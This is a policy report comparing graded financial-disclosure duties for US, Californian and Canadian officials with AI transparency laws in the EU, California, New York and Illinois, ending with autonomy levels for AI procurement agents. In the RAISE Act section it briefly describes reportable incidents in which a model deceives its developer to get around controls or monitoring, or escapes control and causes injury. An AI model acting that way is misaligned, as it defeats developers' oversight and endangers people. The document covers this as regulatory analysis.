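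In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court also limited a rule that covered too many people. The Ethics Reform Act of 1989 had banned federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. One challenger was a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion. The Court struck down the ban for executive branch employees below GS-16, reasoning that most of them had little power to do favors for anyone who paid them. The government faced a heavier burden because the ban restricted speech, which a disclosure form does not do directly. But the Court treated low rank as relevant to whether the rule made sense.

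### The arguments for and against duties set by position

When a rule requires disclosure from everyone in a position, having to file does not imply that an official is suspected of wrongdoing. The Florida opinion describes an earlier case in which Boston's police commissioner demanded tax returns and lists of assets from officers linked with organized crime. Colleagues who learned of such an order could easily guess the reason. A New York battalion chief, however, filed along with 277 others, so filing revealed nothing about his honesty. Opponents can reply that a public report may still embarrass an innocent filer, for example by showing that a family lives beyond its means. The lack of stigma is therefore a better argument for the confidential tier than for the public one.

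Advance notice also makes the duty fairer. A nominee can read the public form before accepting a post, and the Customs employees knew the promotion required a test. But officials already in office when the rules change get no such warning. A judge appointed for life in 1970 had to start publishing his finances in 1979 or give up his post. The argument that he chose public office is much less persuasive for him than for a judge appointed in 1980. Congress could have exempted sitting judges, but many would then have served for decades without filing.

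A suspicion test would give considerable power to whoever decides what looks suspicious. An agency head could demand a report from a troublesome employee but not from a friend. Attaching the duty to the post makes this harder, but officials still choose which posts are covered and can manipulate titles or pay, as the dispute over Musk's unpaid status showed. Supporters of position-based rules can reply that outsiders can challenge a written category, as the Customs union did, whereas the grounds for suspecting one person are usually not public. That reply is weaker for federal confidential filers, because OGE does not require agencies to publish their lists of filing positions.

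The best argument for requiring disclosure by position, without waiting for suspicion, is timing. A contracting officer's stock in a computer maker is not suspicious in itself. By the time his requests for proposals looked slanted toward that company, the agency might already have awarded the contract. A report filed when he took the position would reveal the stock before then, even if the report were kept confidential.

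The main burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Customs found drugs in the samples of only five of the first 3,600 employees it tested. The Supreme Court majority replied that a program meant to prevent harm is not invalid merely because nearly everyone passes. Deterrence may explain the low number. The reply is fair but hard to disprove, since supporters can treat a low count as proof that testing works and a high one as proof that it is needed.

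Families have a stronger complaint than officials because they did not choose public office. New York's law could force a spouse to reveal private finances to the employee as well as to the city. The courts accepted this because officials could easily evade a report that left out spouses, for example by putting a contracting officer's stock in his wife's name. That risk justifies telling a reviewer about her holdings, but it is a much weaker reason to tell the public about a spouse's debt that has nothing to do with the official's work. New York's procedure for withholding items sensibly addresses this problem.

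Disclosure may also discourage good candidates. In the Florida case, the American Civil Liberties Union compared the requirement to filing fees that keep poor candidates off the ballot. The judges answered that people who value privacy can belong to any party or social group, so no group of voters would lose its representatives. This answered the constitutional objection, but a government can still lose able people from every group. A form meant to keep out people with something to hide can also deter honest people who do not want their neighbors to know what they own. None of the three disclosure opinions includes an estimate of how many honest people stay away for this reason.

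## California and Canada: two other ways to grade disclosure

The three federal appeals courts allowed governments to publish officials' finances without showing that each item was relevant to the filer's job. California's highest court had required that connection several years earlier, and the state built its disclosure system around it. A California official's position determines which kinds of interest the report covers, and anyone may read the report. Canada's senior officials report nearly everything to an independent commissioner, and a public registry shows only part of it.

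### Carmel and the relevance requirement

In 1969 the California legislature required public officers and candidates at every level of government to file a public statement of their investments worth more than $10,000. They had to include investments belonging to a spouse or minor child, but not a home or a property used mainly for recreation. Breaking the law was a misdemeanor, and doing so knowingly was a felony. The law left out most civil servants below the top grade in each department or division. Everyone it covered, from legislators to library trustees, had to file the same statement.

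The city of Carmel-by-the-Sea sued the local district attorney before the first statements were due. It named 16 officials who would resign rather than file, including three of the five city council members, four of the seven planning commissioners and three of the five library trustees. The district attorney did not dispute this.

In *City of Carmel-by-the-Sea v. Young* (1970), the Supreme Court of California struck down the whole law by five votes to two. The majority held that the constitutional right to privacy covered personal finances, so the state could intrude on them only for a compelling reason and with a narrowly drawn law. It accepted that preventing conflicts of interest was a proper aim, but found that the legislature had made no effort to connect the disclosures to the filers' duties. For example, a library trustee had to publicly disclose an investment across the country even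 if nothing the library did could affect it.

The majority also thought the state could clearly do better. It counted more than 85 California conflict-of-interest provisions and found that all dealt with interests related to an official's duties. Directors of a levee district, for example, could have no interest in property the district bought. The majority left room for much broader disclosure by legislators and perhaps some other officials.

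Justice Mosk dissented, calling the lawsuit contrived because the two sides were friendly and nobody faced prosecution. If some officials valued their privacy more than their posts, he wrote, other residents of Carmel would come forward to serve. He also doubted that any investment above $10,000 could be irrelevant to an official "in this era of vast conglomerate empires." That argument is strong for a city council, whose decisions touch most local businesses, but weak for library trustees. It does identify a real difficulty with the majority's approach, because whoever decides in advance which interests are relevant may not foresee every decision the official will make.

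### The narrower law of 1973

The legislature tried again in 1973 with a law that required disclosure only from officials in listed positions, such as statewide officers, county supervisors, mayors, council members, planning commissioners and city managers. Each agency could decide whether its other staff had to disclose anything. Filers reported investments and real estate worth more than $1,000 but stated only whether each was worth more than $10,000. They could leave out any interest that their official decisions "could not" materially affect.

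Officials in Nevada County, California, challenged this law too, and several again threatened to resign. In *County of Nevada v. MacMillen* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld it without dissent. The court thought the law resolved the main objections the court had raised in the Carmel case, because it covered fewer people, asked for less detail and exempted unrelated holdings. For example, a filer would not normally have to report a spouse's property outside the county. The court also read the income rules narrowly, so a landlord would report the building and its income but not the tenants' names.

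The challengers objected that the list of filers left out assessors and county lawyers, who also have considerable power. The court answered that the legislature could choose which high-level officials to cover, and that agencies could add others. This answer resembles the later ruling that upheld New York's salary threshold despite its imperfections.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result but saw no significant difference between the two laws. He wrote that his colleagues had put both on the same scale and "this time they read the weight differently." He was partly right, because the 1973 law treated all real estate and business interests within an official's jurisdiction as relevant, so a council member with local investments gained little. But library trustees no longer had to file unless their agency required it, and the council member could leave out a farm in another state.

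Neither case offers good evidence about whether disclosure drives people out of office. Carmel's officials only threatened to leave, and the parties in the Nevada County case presented no factual evidence at trial.

### The Political Reform Act and its local codes

California voters approved the Political Reform Act as Proposition 9 on June 4, 1974, thirteen days before the Nevada County ruling. The act also treats named high officials differently from other staff, but it requires every agency to set graded disclosure requirements for the rest of its staff. A state agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), administers the act.

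California's *Government Code section 87200* lists the high officials who must broadly disclose their investments, real estate and income. They include elected state officers, judges, county supervisors, mayors, council members, city managers, planning commissioners, and officials who manage public investments. The list is based on office rather than pay, so it includes a planning commissioner who is paid little or nothing but votes on what people may build.

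Other staff file if they are "designated employees." According to the FPPC's *Conflict of Interest Code Rules*, an agency must designate every position that involves making or taking part in decisions that may foreseeably have a material effect on a financial interest. *CA Gov't Code Section 82019* expressly covers state employees who negotiate or sign competitively bid contracts, unless their role is clerical. It excludes unpaid members of purely advisory boards, whereas federal advisory committee members normally file confidential reports.

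Each agency lists its designated positions in a conflict-of-interest code and assigns each position one or more disclosure categories. A category describes a kind of financial interest, such as land in the city or income from the city's suppliers. Employees report only the interests in their own categories. The FPPC applies the principle of the Carmel decision by telling agencies that a category must not make people disclose private finances unrelated to their public work.

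The code has the force of law, but under *Government Code Section 87303* it takes effect only after a reviewing body approves it. That body has 90 days to approve the code, revise it or send it back. Under *Government Code section 87309*, it must reject a code that doesn't adequately distinguish between employees with different powers. When a local agency writes or revises its code, *Government Code section 87311* gives employees and residents the right to notice and a fair chance to comment. Agencies must review their codes every two years.

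In California, employees and high officials file the same form, the Statement of Economic Interests (Form 700), and both groups' statements are public. State law forbids agencies to ask for identification from anyone who wants to see a statement, whereas people who request a federal executive's report must identify themselves.

### A purchasing officer and a planner

Cities can adopt the FPPC's model text instead of writing their own code. The City of San Rafael's *Conflict of Interest Code Update* (2024) contains a council resolution that readopts this text and attaches a revised list of positions and categories. The model text is the same for every agency that uses it, so each agency grades disclosure through its list.

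The City of Lomita (2021) uses four numbered disclosure categories. Its neighborhood preservation officer reports under category 1 only, a recreation supervisor under categories 1 to 3, and a senior civil engineer under all four. The council, the planning commission and the city manager are outside the code because they already file under section 87200. Lomita also designates consultants, so working for the city on contract does not by itself exempt someone from disclosure.

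Suppose, for example, that a city has two disclosure categories. The purchasing officer's category covers companies that sell goods or services to the city, and the planner's covers land in the city and companies that develop it. Each official owns a rental house in the city, stock in a computer maker that supplies the city, and a stake in a local homebuilder that does no work for the city.

| Interest | Purchasing officer | Planner |
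|---|---|---|
| Stock in the computer maker | Reports it | Leaves it out |
| Rental house in the city | Leaves it out | Reports it |
| Stake in the homebuilder | Leaves it out | Reports it |

A federal contracting officer with the same investments would list all three on his confidential form, and a reviewer would pick out the ones that mattered. California decides which investments matter before anyone files, which protects privacy better because nobody in government learns about the purchasing officer's rental house.

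But the California system works badly when a job changes. Suppose the planner joins a committee that chooses computers for the planning department. His stock now conflicts with his work, but his statement does not show it because the stock is outside his disclosure category. The act still bars him from influencing the purchase if he has a financial interest in it. Until the city amends its code, though, the rule depends on his honesty and memory, and the next review may be nearly two years away.

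An agency can avoid this problem by assigning broad categories to everyone, but it then loses most of the benefit of grading. Lomita gives its senior accountant and its recreation and facilities manager the same four categories as its public works director. A small district could go further and put all its listed positions in one category, which may be reasonable where a handful of people share most of the work. Such a code is also the easiest to write, and the requirement to distinguish between employees is effective only to the extent that it is enforced. The city council enforces it for a city's departments, and has little reason to challenge the categories its own managers choose.

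### New items on the California form

The FPPC's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2026) describes two additions to the statements. Since January 1, 2026, officials listed in section 87200 have had to report any job offer they have accepted, including the date, the position, and the employer's name, address and line of business. From January 1, 2027, filers must report cryptocurrency and other digital financial assets as they do other investments.

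The cryptocurrency rule fits the category system, since a designated employee will report a digital asset only if it falls within an assigned category. The job-offer rule does not fit, because it applies only to the high officials. A purchasing officer who has agreed to work for one of the city's suppliers does not have to report the new job under this rule, though few interests could matter more to her work. The legislature could have required designated employees to report accepted offers from employers in their assigned categories.

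### Canada's two classes of office holder

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act, in force since 2007, covers "public office holders", a group that includes ministers, their staff and advisers, and most people the cabinet appoints to federal posts. They may not make decisions that would further their own private interests or those of relatives or friends, use inside information for private gain, or take part in matters in which they have a conflict. Most career civil servants come under separate rules, so a Canadian purchasing officer is normally outside the act.

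Only "reporting" public office holders have to disclose their finances. They include ministers, parliamentary secretaries (members of Parliament who assist ministers), ministerial staff who work an average of at least 15 hours a week, ministerial advisers, and full-time cabinet appointees. Part-time appointees are included if they receive an annual salary and benefits. A part-time tribunal member paid by the day must follow the conduct rules but does not file a report.

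A reporting office holder has 60 days after appointment to send a confidential report to the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner. The report lists assets with estimated values, debts, recent and expected income, and outside activities from the previous two years. Ministers and parliamentary secretaries must also make reasonable efforts to include their families' finances. Office holders have 120 days from appointment to make the public declarations that go into the registry.

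If the full-time head of a federal board owns a rental house and $90,000 of shares in a listed computer maker, and owes a friend $12,000, the Commissioner learns about all three, including the amounts. The board head must sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, where a trustee manages them without telling her what he does, unless the Commissioner considers them too small to pose any risk. The registry lists the rental house but normally not its value. The debt stays confidential.

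If she became a minister, the registry would also show the friend's name and a description of the debt, but not the amount. Unlike other reporting office holders, ministers and parliamentary secretaries must publicly declare debts of $10,000 or more. The Commissioner would know the same facts about the debt in either job.

Canada's act removes some conflicts instead of only revealing them, so the public can manage with less information. A U.S. federal executive may keep her computer stock and stay out of related matters, while the head of a Canadian board generally must give up control of hers. A blind trust is an imperfect remedy because the official knows what she put into it and can guess that the trustee has kept some of it.

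The Canadian definition of an adviser would also have made the dispute over Elon Musk's unpaid status much simpler. Anyone who holds a position in a minister's office and gives policy advice is a ministerial adviser, whether paid or unpaid, full-time or part-time. Advisers must report, and generally may not run a business while in the post. An influential friend who advises a minister informally can still fall outside the definition, because it requires a position in the office.

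### How the three designs compare

| | Federal executive branch (U.S.) | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes with position | Who may read the report | Which interests it covers | How much the public sees of what the Commissioner knows |
| Main reader | The public for senior officials, the agency for others | The public | The Commissioner |
| Who decides which posts are covered | Congress by rank, agencies by duties | State law for high offices, agencies for other posts | Parliament, mostly by type of appointment |

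California's categories best prevent the collection of irrelevant facts about ordinary staff. A federal executive has to publicly disclose a bank account unrelated to her work, and a Canadian office holder has to describe one to the Commissioner. But California publishes the reports of officials the federal government would put in its confidential tier. For example, the public can read about a city purchasing officer's stock, while a federal contracting officer's holdings stay confidential. Which officer has lost more privacy depends on whether officials mind more about how much they reveal or who learns it.

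Canada discloses less to the public but places a heavier burden on officials, since selling an investment can cost them much more than listing it. That burden is easier to justify for ministers and agency heads than it would be for factory inspectors.

The federal rank test is the easiest to run because it needs only payroll records. Canada's definitions are nearly as simple, and one office can review the reports because the act leaves out most civil servants. A single commissioner probably couldn't read the 400,000 or so confidential reports that American agencies require each year. California's system is the most demanding, since every city, county and special district needs a code that matches its jobs and must keep it up to date. Its reports are shorter, though, which should save filers some time.

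Each design also gives officials a different way to avoid disclosure. A federal agency can set pay below the threshold or leave out a salary. A Canadian minister can employ an aide for 14 hours a week, though calling the aide an adviser would restore the reporting duty. A California agency can write a category too narrowly. For example, if the purchasing officer's category covered only companies that already had city contracts, he could leave out stock in a company bidding for its first one.

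Outsiders have a better chance of noticing the California maneuver, because the code is public and residents can object before the agency adopts it. The Canadian system relies more on the Commissioner, who serves a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause and at the request of the House of Commons. The director of the Office of Government Ethics has no such protection. But the Commissioner's penalties are weak, at most $500 for failing to meet a reporting duty.

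The federal government could publish a list of positions, as California does, without making any more reports public. When the Office of Government Ethics rejected such lists in 2006, California had required them from even its smallest local agencies for three decades.

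## AI laws that set transparency duties by use and by size

Ethics laws sort officials by rank or by what their jobs let them decide, and AI laws make similar divisions. The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on systems meant for sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing, and on models trained with very large amounts of computing. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds by the amount of computing and the developer's revenue. None of these laws has tiers based on how far an AI system acts without human review.

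### High-risk uses in the European Union

The AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas in the annex, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

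The EU AI Act's use-based test works like the function test for confidential filers. A language model is part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants, but not when it suggests recipes. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, notes an early estimate that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. That is close to the share of federal employees who file no financial report.

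The provider, usually the company that built the system, classifies it before putting it on the market. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, even if nobody has used it yet. An agency applying the federal function test should look at the work an employee actually does, whereas the EU rule relies on something closer to a written job description. A customer that turns a general office tool into one for screening applicants takes on the provider's duties.

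### Exemptions and human review

Some systems in the Annex III areas escape the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the text of the exemption, which covers systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence decisions. The system must be intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
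- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that flags grades that differ from a teacher's usual marking could qualify for the exemption under the third condition. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates them by processing their personal data, can never qualify.

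The conditions resemble the supervision criterion for officials, but human review does less to exempt an AI system. Close review by superiors can excuse a federal grant analyst from filing. According to Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

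The European Commission gives the example of a tool that matches jobseekers with vacancies. The exemption does not cover this tool because its recommendations directly affect which candidates an employer hears about. OGE reasoned similarly about the GS-14 special assistant whose advice counted as policy-making.

Under the EU approach, an AI system's class does not depend on how carefully the human reviewer reads. This avoids a weakness in the supervision criterion, where an ethics office may not notice when a supervisor stops reading the files. The drawback is that a company cannot improve its system's classification by checking every recommendation.

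The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these rules by February 2, 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation that May.

### What the EU register shows

Providers of most Annex III systems must enter them in an EU database before selling them. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the entry contains, including the system's name, intended purpose, instructions for use, and a concise description of its data and operating logic. Providers give more detailed technical documentation to national authorities and the bodies that certify systems. Canada's arrangement is similar, in that the public sees only part of the full report the Commissioner receives.

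Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register that use and summarize their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, but private companies acting for themselves do not have to. A resident can therefore learn from the register that a city scores benefit claims with AI, but a rejected job applicant cannot use it to find out which employers use a listed hiring tool.

Providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must register too. This is more open than the federal practice for confidential filers, since OGE declined to make agencies publish even the titles of filing positions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, kept the registration duty and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." But it shortened the entry, so providers still name the condition they rely on but no longer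 summarize their grounds or list the countries where the system is available.

The summary of grounds was the most useful part for outsiders. If a company describes its applicant-screening tool as only preparatory, a rejected applicant or a competitor can still see that claim but no longer the reasoning behind it. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, which the provider must write before selling the system.

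Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, these entries also omit the description of data and operating logic, the instructions for use, and the summaries of impact assessments. If a provider claims an exemption, the restricted entry does not have to name the condition the provider relies on. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers instead.

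Federal ethics law makes more information public about officials with more power, but the EU register publishes less about some of the most powerful uses of AI, which can contribute to an arrest or a refusal of asylum. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* calls transparency "particularly important" in such uses because the people affected are often vulnerable. Police can reasonably argue that suspects would exploit a description of how a system works. This justifies withholding that description, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the system's name and general purpose.

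Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems covered through product safety law have until August 2, 2028. The postponement does not mention the section that contains the registration duty, but that duty can hardly work until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

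Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Congress gave sitting federal judges no such exemption from financial disclosure in 1978. An exemption is easier to justify for a judge, who has a personal interest in privacy, than for a hiring tool that may keep screening applicants for years.

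### The 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The main threshold in these rules is closer to a rank test. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

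The presumption works in only one direction, and a provider can contest it. To do so, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A federal executive above GS-15 has no similar way to argue that her job carries little power.

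The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists criteria including the number of users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. This power resembles the OGE director's authority to find a position "of equal classification," which could have made Elon Musk a public filer. The Commission's power has clearer criteria, and an alert from an independent scientific panel can prompt the Commission to use it.

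Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training and keep technical documentation that regulators can request. Those whose models have systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to regulators. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that these extra duties also apply to open-source models, although their providers can be exempt from some of the basic ones.

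### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity." Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align the act with California's law. Illinois followed that summer with SB 315.

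Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three states use the same two thresholds. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer of such models is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The text published by the New York State Senate counts later training as well as the original run toward its threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The EU threshold would already have covered the original model.

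New York's RAISE Act sets duties for developers that use enough computing power, and adds more for those with enough revenue. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that a large developer's transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

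| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits |
| Public documents | Frameworks and transparency reports | Same | Same |
| Safety incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
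| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year for large developers |

The states receive some information that the public does not. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and instead publishes anonymized totals. Large developers also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. That use can begin months before the public hears of a model. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

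New York also collects a disclosure statement from large developers. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Of the three laws' requirements, this one most resembles an official's financial report.

Illinois requires an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance with the framework requirements every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials. The audit therefore goes further than financial disclosure, where reviewers normally see only the reports that officials file.

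But the developer hires the auditor and writes the framework, so one with modest commitments may pass the audit easily. A discussion draft in Congress would let the federal government license and oversee the auditors, making it harder for a developer to choose a lenient one.

### How far autonomy counts

The main triggers in these laws measure different things:

| Trigger | Where | What it measures |
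|---|---|---|
| Annex III use | EU | Use |
| Article 6(3) exemption | EU | Use, including influence on decisions |
| 10^25 operations | EU | Capability, estimated from computing |
| Commission designation | EU | Capability, number of users, autonomy and tools |
| 10^26 operations | Three states | Capability, estimated from computing |
| $500 million in revenue | Three states | Developer size |
| Loss of control or deception | New York | Autonomy, once an incident has occurred |

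Autonomy has the most influence on an EU designation. The European Commission states in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive." It also explains that AI agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary tests. The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI only in a list of technologies that certifying bodies may be qualified to assess.

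Under state laws, a model's autonomy affects what its developer reports but not whether the law covers the developer. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists two relevant incidents. One is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers file these reports after something has gone wrong, whereas officials file before their holdings influence a decision.

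The company that decides what an agent can do on its own may also have no duties under the state laws. Suppose a small firm rents access to a frontier model and lets it move money between the firm's accounts without approval. The model's developer must publish its reports, but the firm is not a frontier developer because it didn't train a model. In the EU, the firm's agent would probably also fall outside the high-risk class, because managing a company's own cash is not an Annex III use.

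### Computing and revenue as substitutes for power

Computing, like salary, is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Tests of capability take longer, and their results depend on the tester's skill. The Second Circuit accepted New York City's salary threshold partly because examining every job would have been too much work. That argument is weaker for AI because there are few enough very large models for regulators to examine each one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful now exceed 10^26 operations.

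Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on computing power.

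In 2024, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computing thresholds as a first filter, to be followed by a closer look at a model's capabilities. The EU rules fit that defense fairly well because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. California has no comparable procedure. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

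A fixed threshold for training compute also becomes less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers can match an older model's abilities with less computing, so a dangerous new model may fall below the threshold. A model can also do better on hard tasks when its operator uses more computing to run it, and the threshold doesn't count that computing. Safety researchers therefore have reason to want a lower threshold or direct tests of capability.

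Developers can point out that a fixed compute threshold will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be ordinary by then. The pay threshold for public filers, by contrast, rises with the General Schedule. The EU requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission still has to decide whether to lower it because methods have improved or raise it because training runs have grown.

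Revenue is easier to defend as a measure of what a company can afford than of what its models can do. A framework and an annual audit would burden a small developer more than a large one. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell can afford both, and it escapes the "large" category because it lacks revenue, much as Musk avoided a public report because his post was unpaid. New York's original act avoided this problem by measuring developers by their spending on computing for training. The amendments replaced that measure with revenue to match California's, which made the law simpler for companies operating in both states but allowed well-funded laboratories without revenue to escape the category.

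The number of people who use a model may be a better sign of its influence than either figure. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, covers this measure, and the Commission can already consider user numbers when deciding whether to designate a model. But user numbers don't distinguish a chatbot that drafts emails for approval from an agent that sends them without anyone reading them first.

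## An AI procurement agent: applying the officials' tests to autonomy

Researchers and companies have begun to grade AI agents by how far they act without human review, although European and American AI laws do not set transparency tiers this way. These grading scales measure something close to the level of supervision that helps decide whether a federal employee must file a confidential report. Purchasing is a good field for testing the comparison because the ethics rules already require contracting officers, but not typists, to file.

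### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's part in the work:

- Operator (L1): the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator (L2): the user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
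- Consultant (L3): the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Approver (L4): the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential step.
- Observer (L5): the user can watch the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

In their view, the developer chooses the level of autonomy, and a more capable model does not have to be more autonomous. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could work without supervision and still affect very little.

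Newer schemes keep that separation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space," the actions its tools and permissions allow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) grades agents from A0, which may only observe, to A4, which may act and delegate limited authority to other agents, and treats permission to take part in an action separately from the grade.

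The function test for officials covers both an employee's decisions and the supervision of those decisions. An autonomy level measures only supervision, so a rule based on autonomy alone would put an unsupervised calculator in its top tier.

A rule would also have to define its levels in words, because the same term can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, includes two scales with a "consultant" level. In one, the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. In the other, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

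Some organizations already apply stricter oversight to agents at higher levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organizations build internally, adopts the five levels above and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Lower-level agents get a light review, middle-level agents get an impact assessment, and top-level agents may need an architecture review and testing. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

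Outsiders learn much less about agents than the organizations that run them do. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Voluntary disclosure did not rise with autonomy, and the gaps were largest for the kinds of agent that can run with the most autonomy. Nothing was public for 66 percent of the entries for business workflow agents and 60 percent for browser agents, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. The developer's size may explain much of this, since the large AI companies published the most about safety and several of them make chat assistants.

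In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe ways to watch deployed agents, including identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They suggest collecting more detail where the risk is higher, and they compare such measures with the government records, freedom of information requests and public reports that let citizens monitor officials. The proposals below for a purchasing office extend that comparison to financial disclosure tiers. They are original to this report and do not come from any of these frameworks.

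### The function test applied to one agent's four jobs

Suppose a federal agency hands the work of its purchasing office to an AI agent in four stages. The office buys computers, and the company that developed the agent has a business partnership with one of the computer makers.

At first the agent only files contract documents and updates a database. Its human counterpart is the GS-5 procurement assistant, whom the agency can exclude from financial disclosure because she makes no decisions about contracts. The agent may run all night with nobody able to steer it, which would put it at L5, but it exercises no judgment over purchases, so an ordinary record of the files it opened and changed is enough. The agency should still name it in a public list of agents and their duties. A bidder who learns that the agent has been rejecting late bids could then show that this is outside its listed duties.

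Next the agent scores bids, and staff read each bid again before they choose a winner. The agent's role here matches that of the GS-13 grant reviewer, who uses significant judgment but need not file under the main test because superiors check the analysis. IMDA's framework describes a similar arrangement at Bank of Singapore, where agents draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth and human reviewers validate and approve them.

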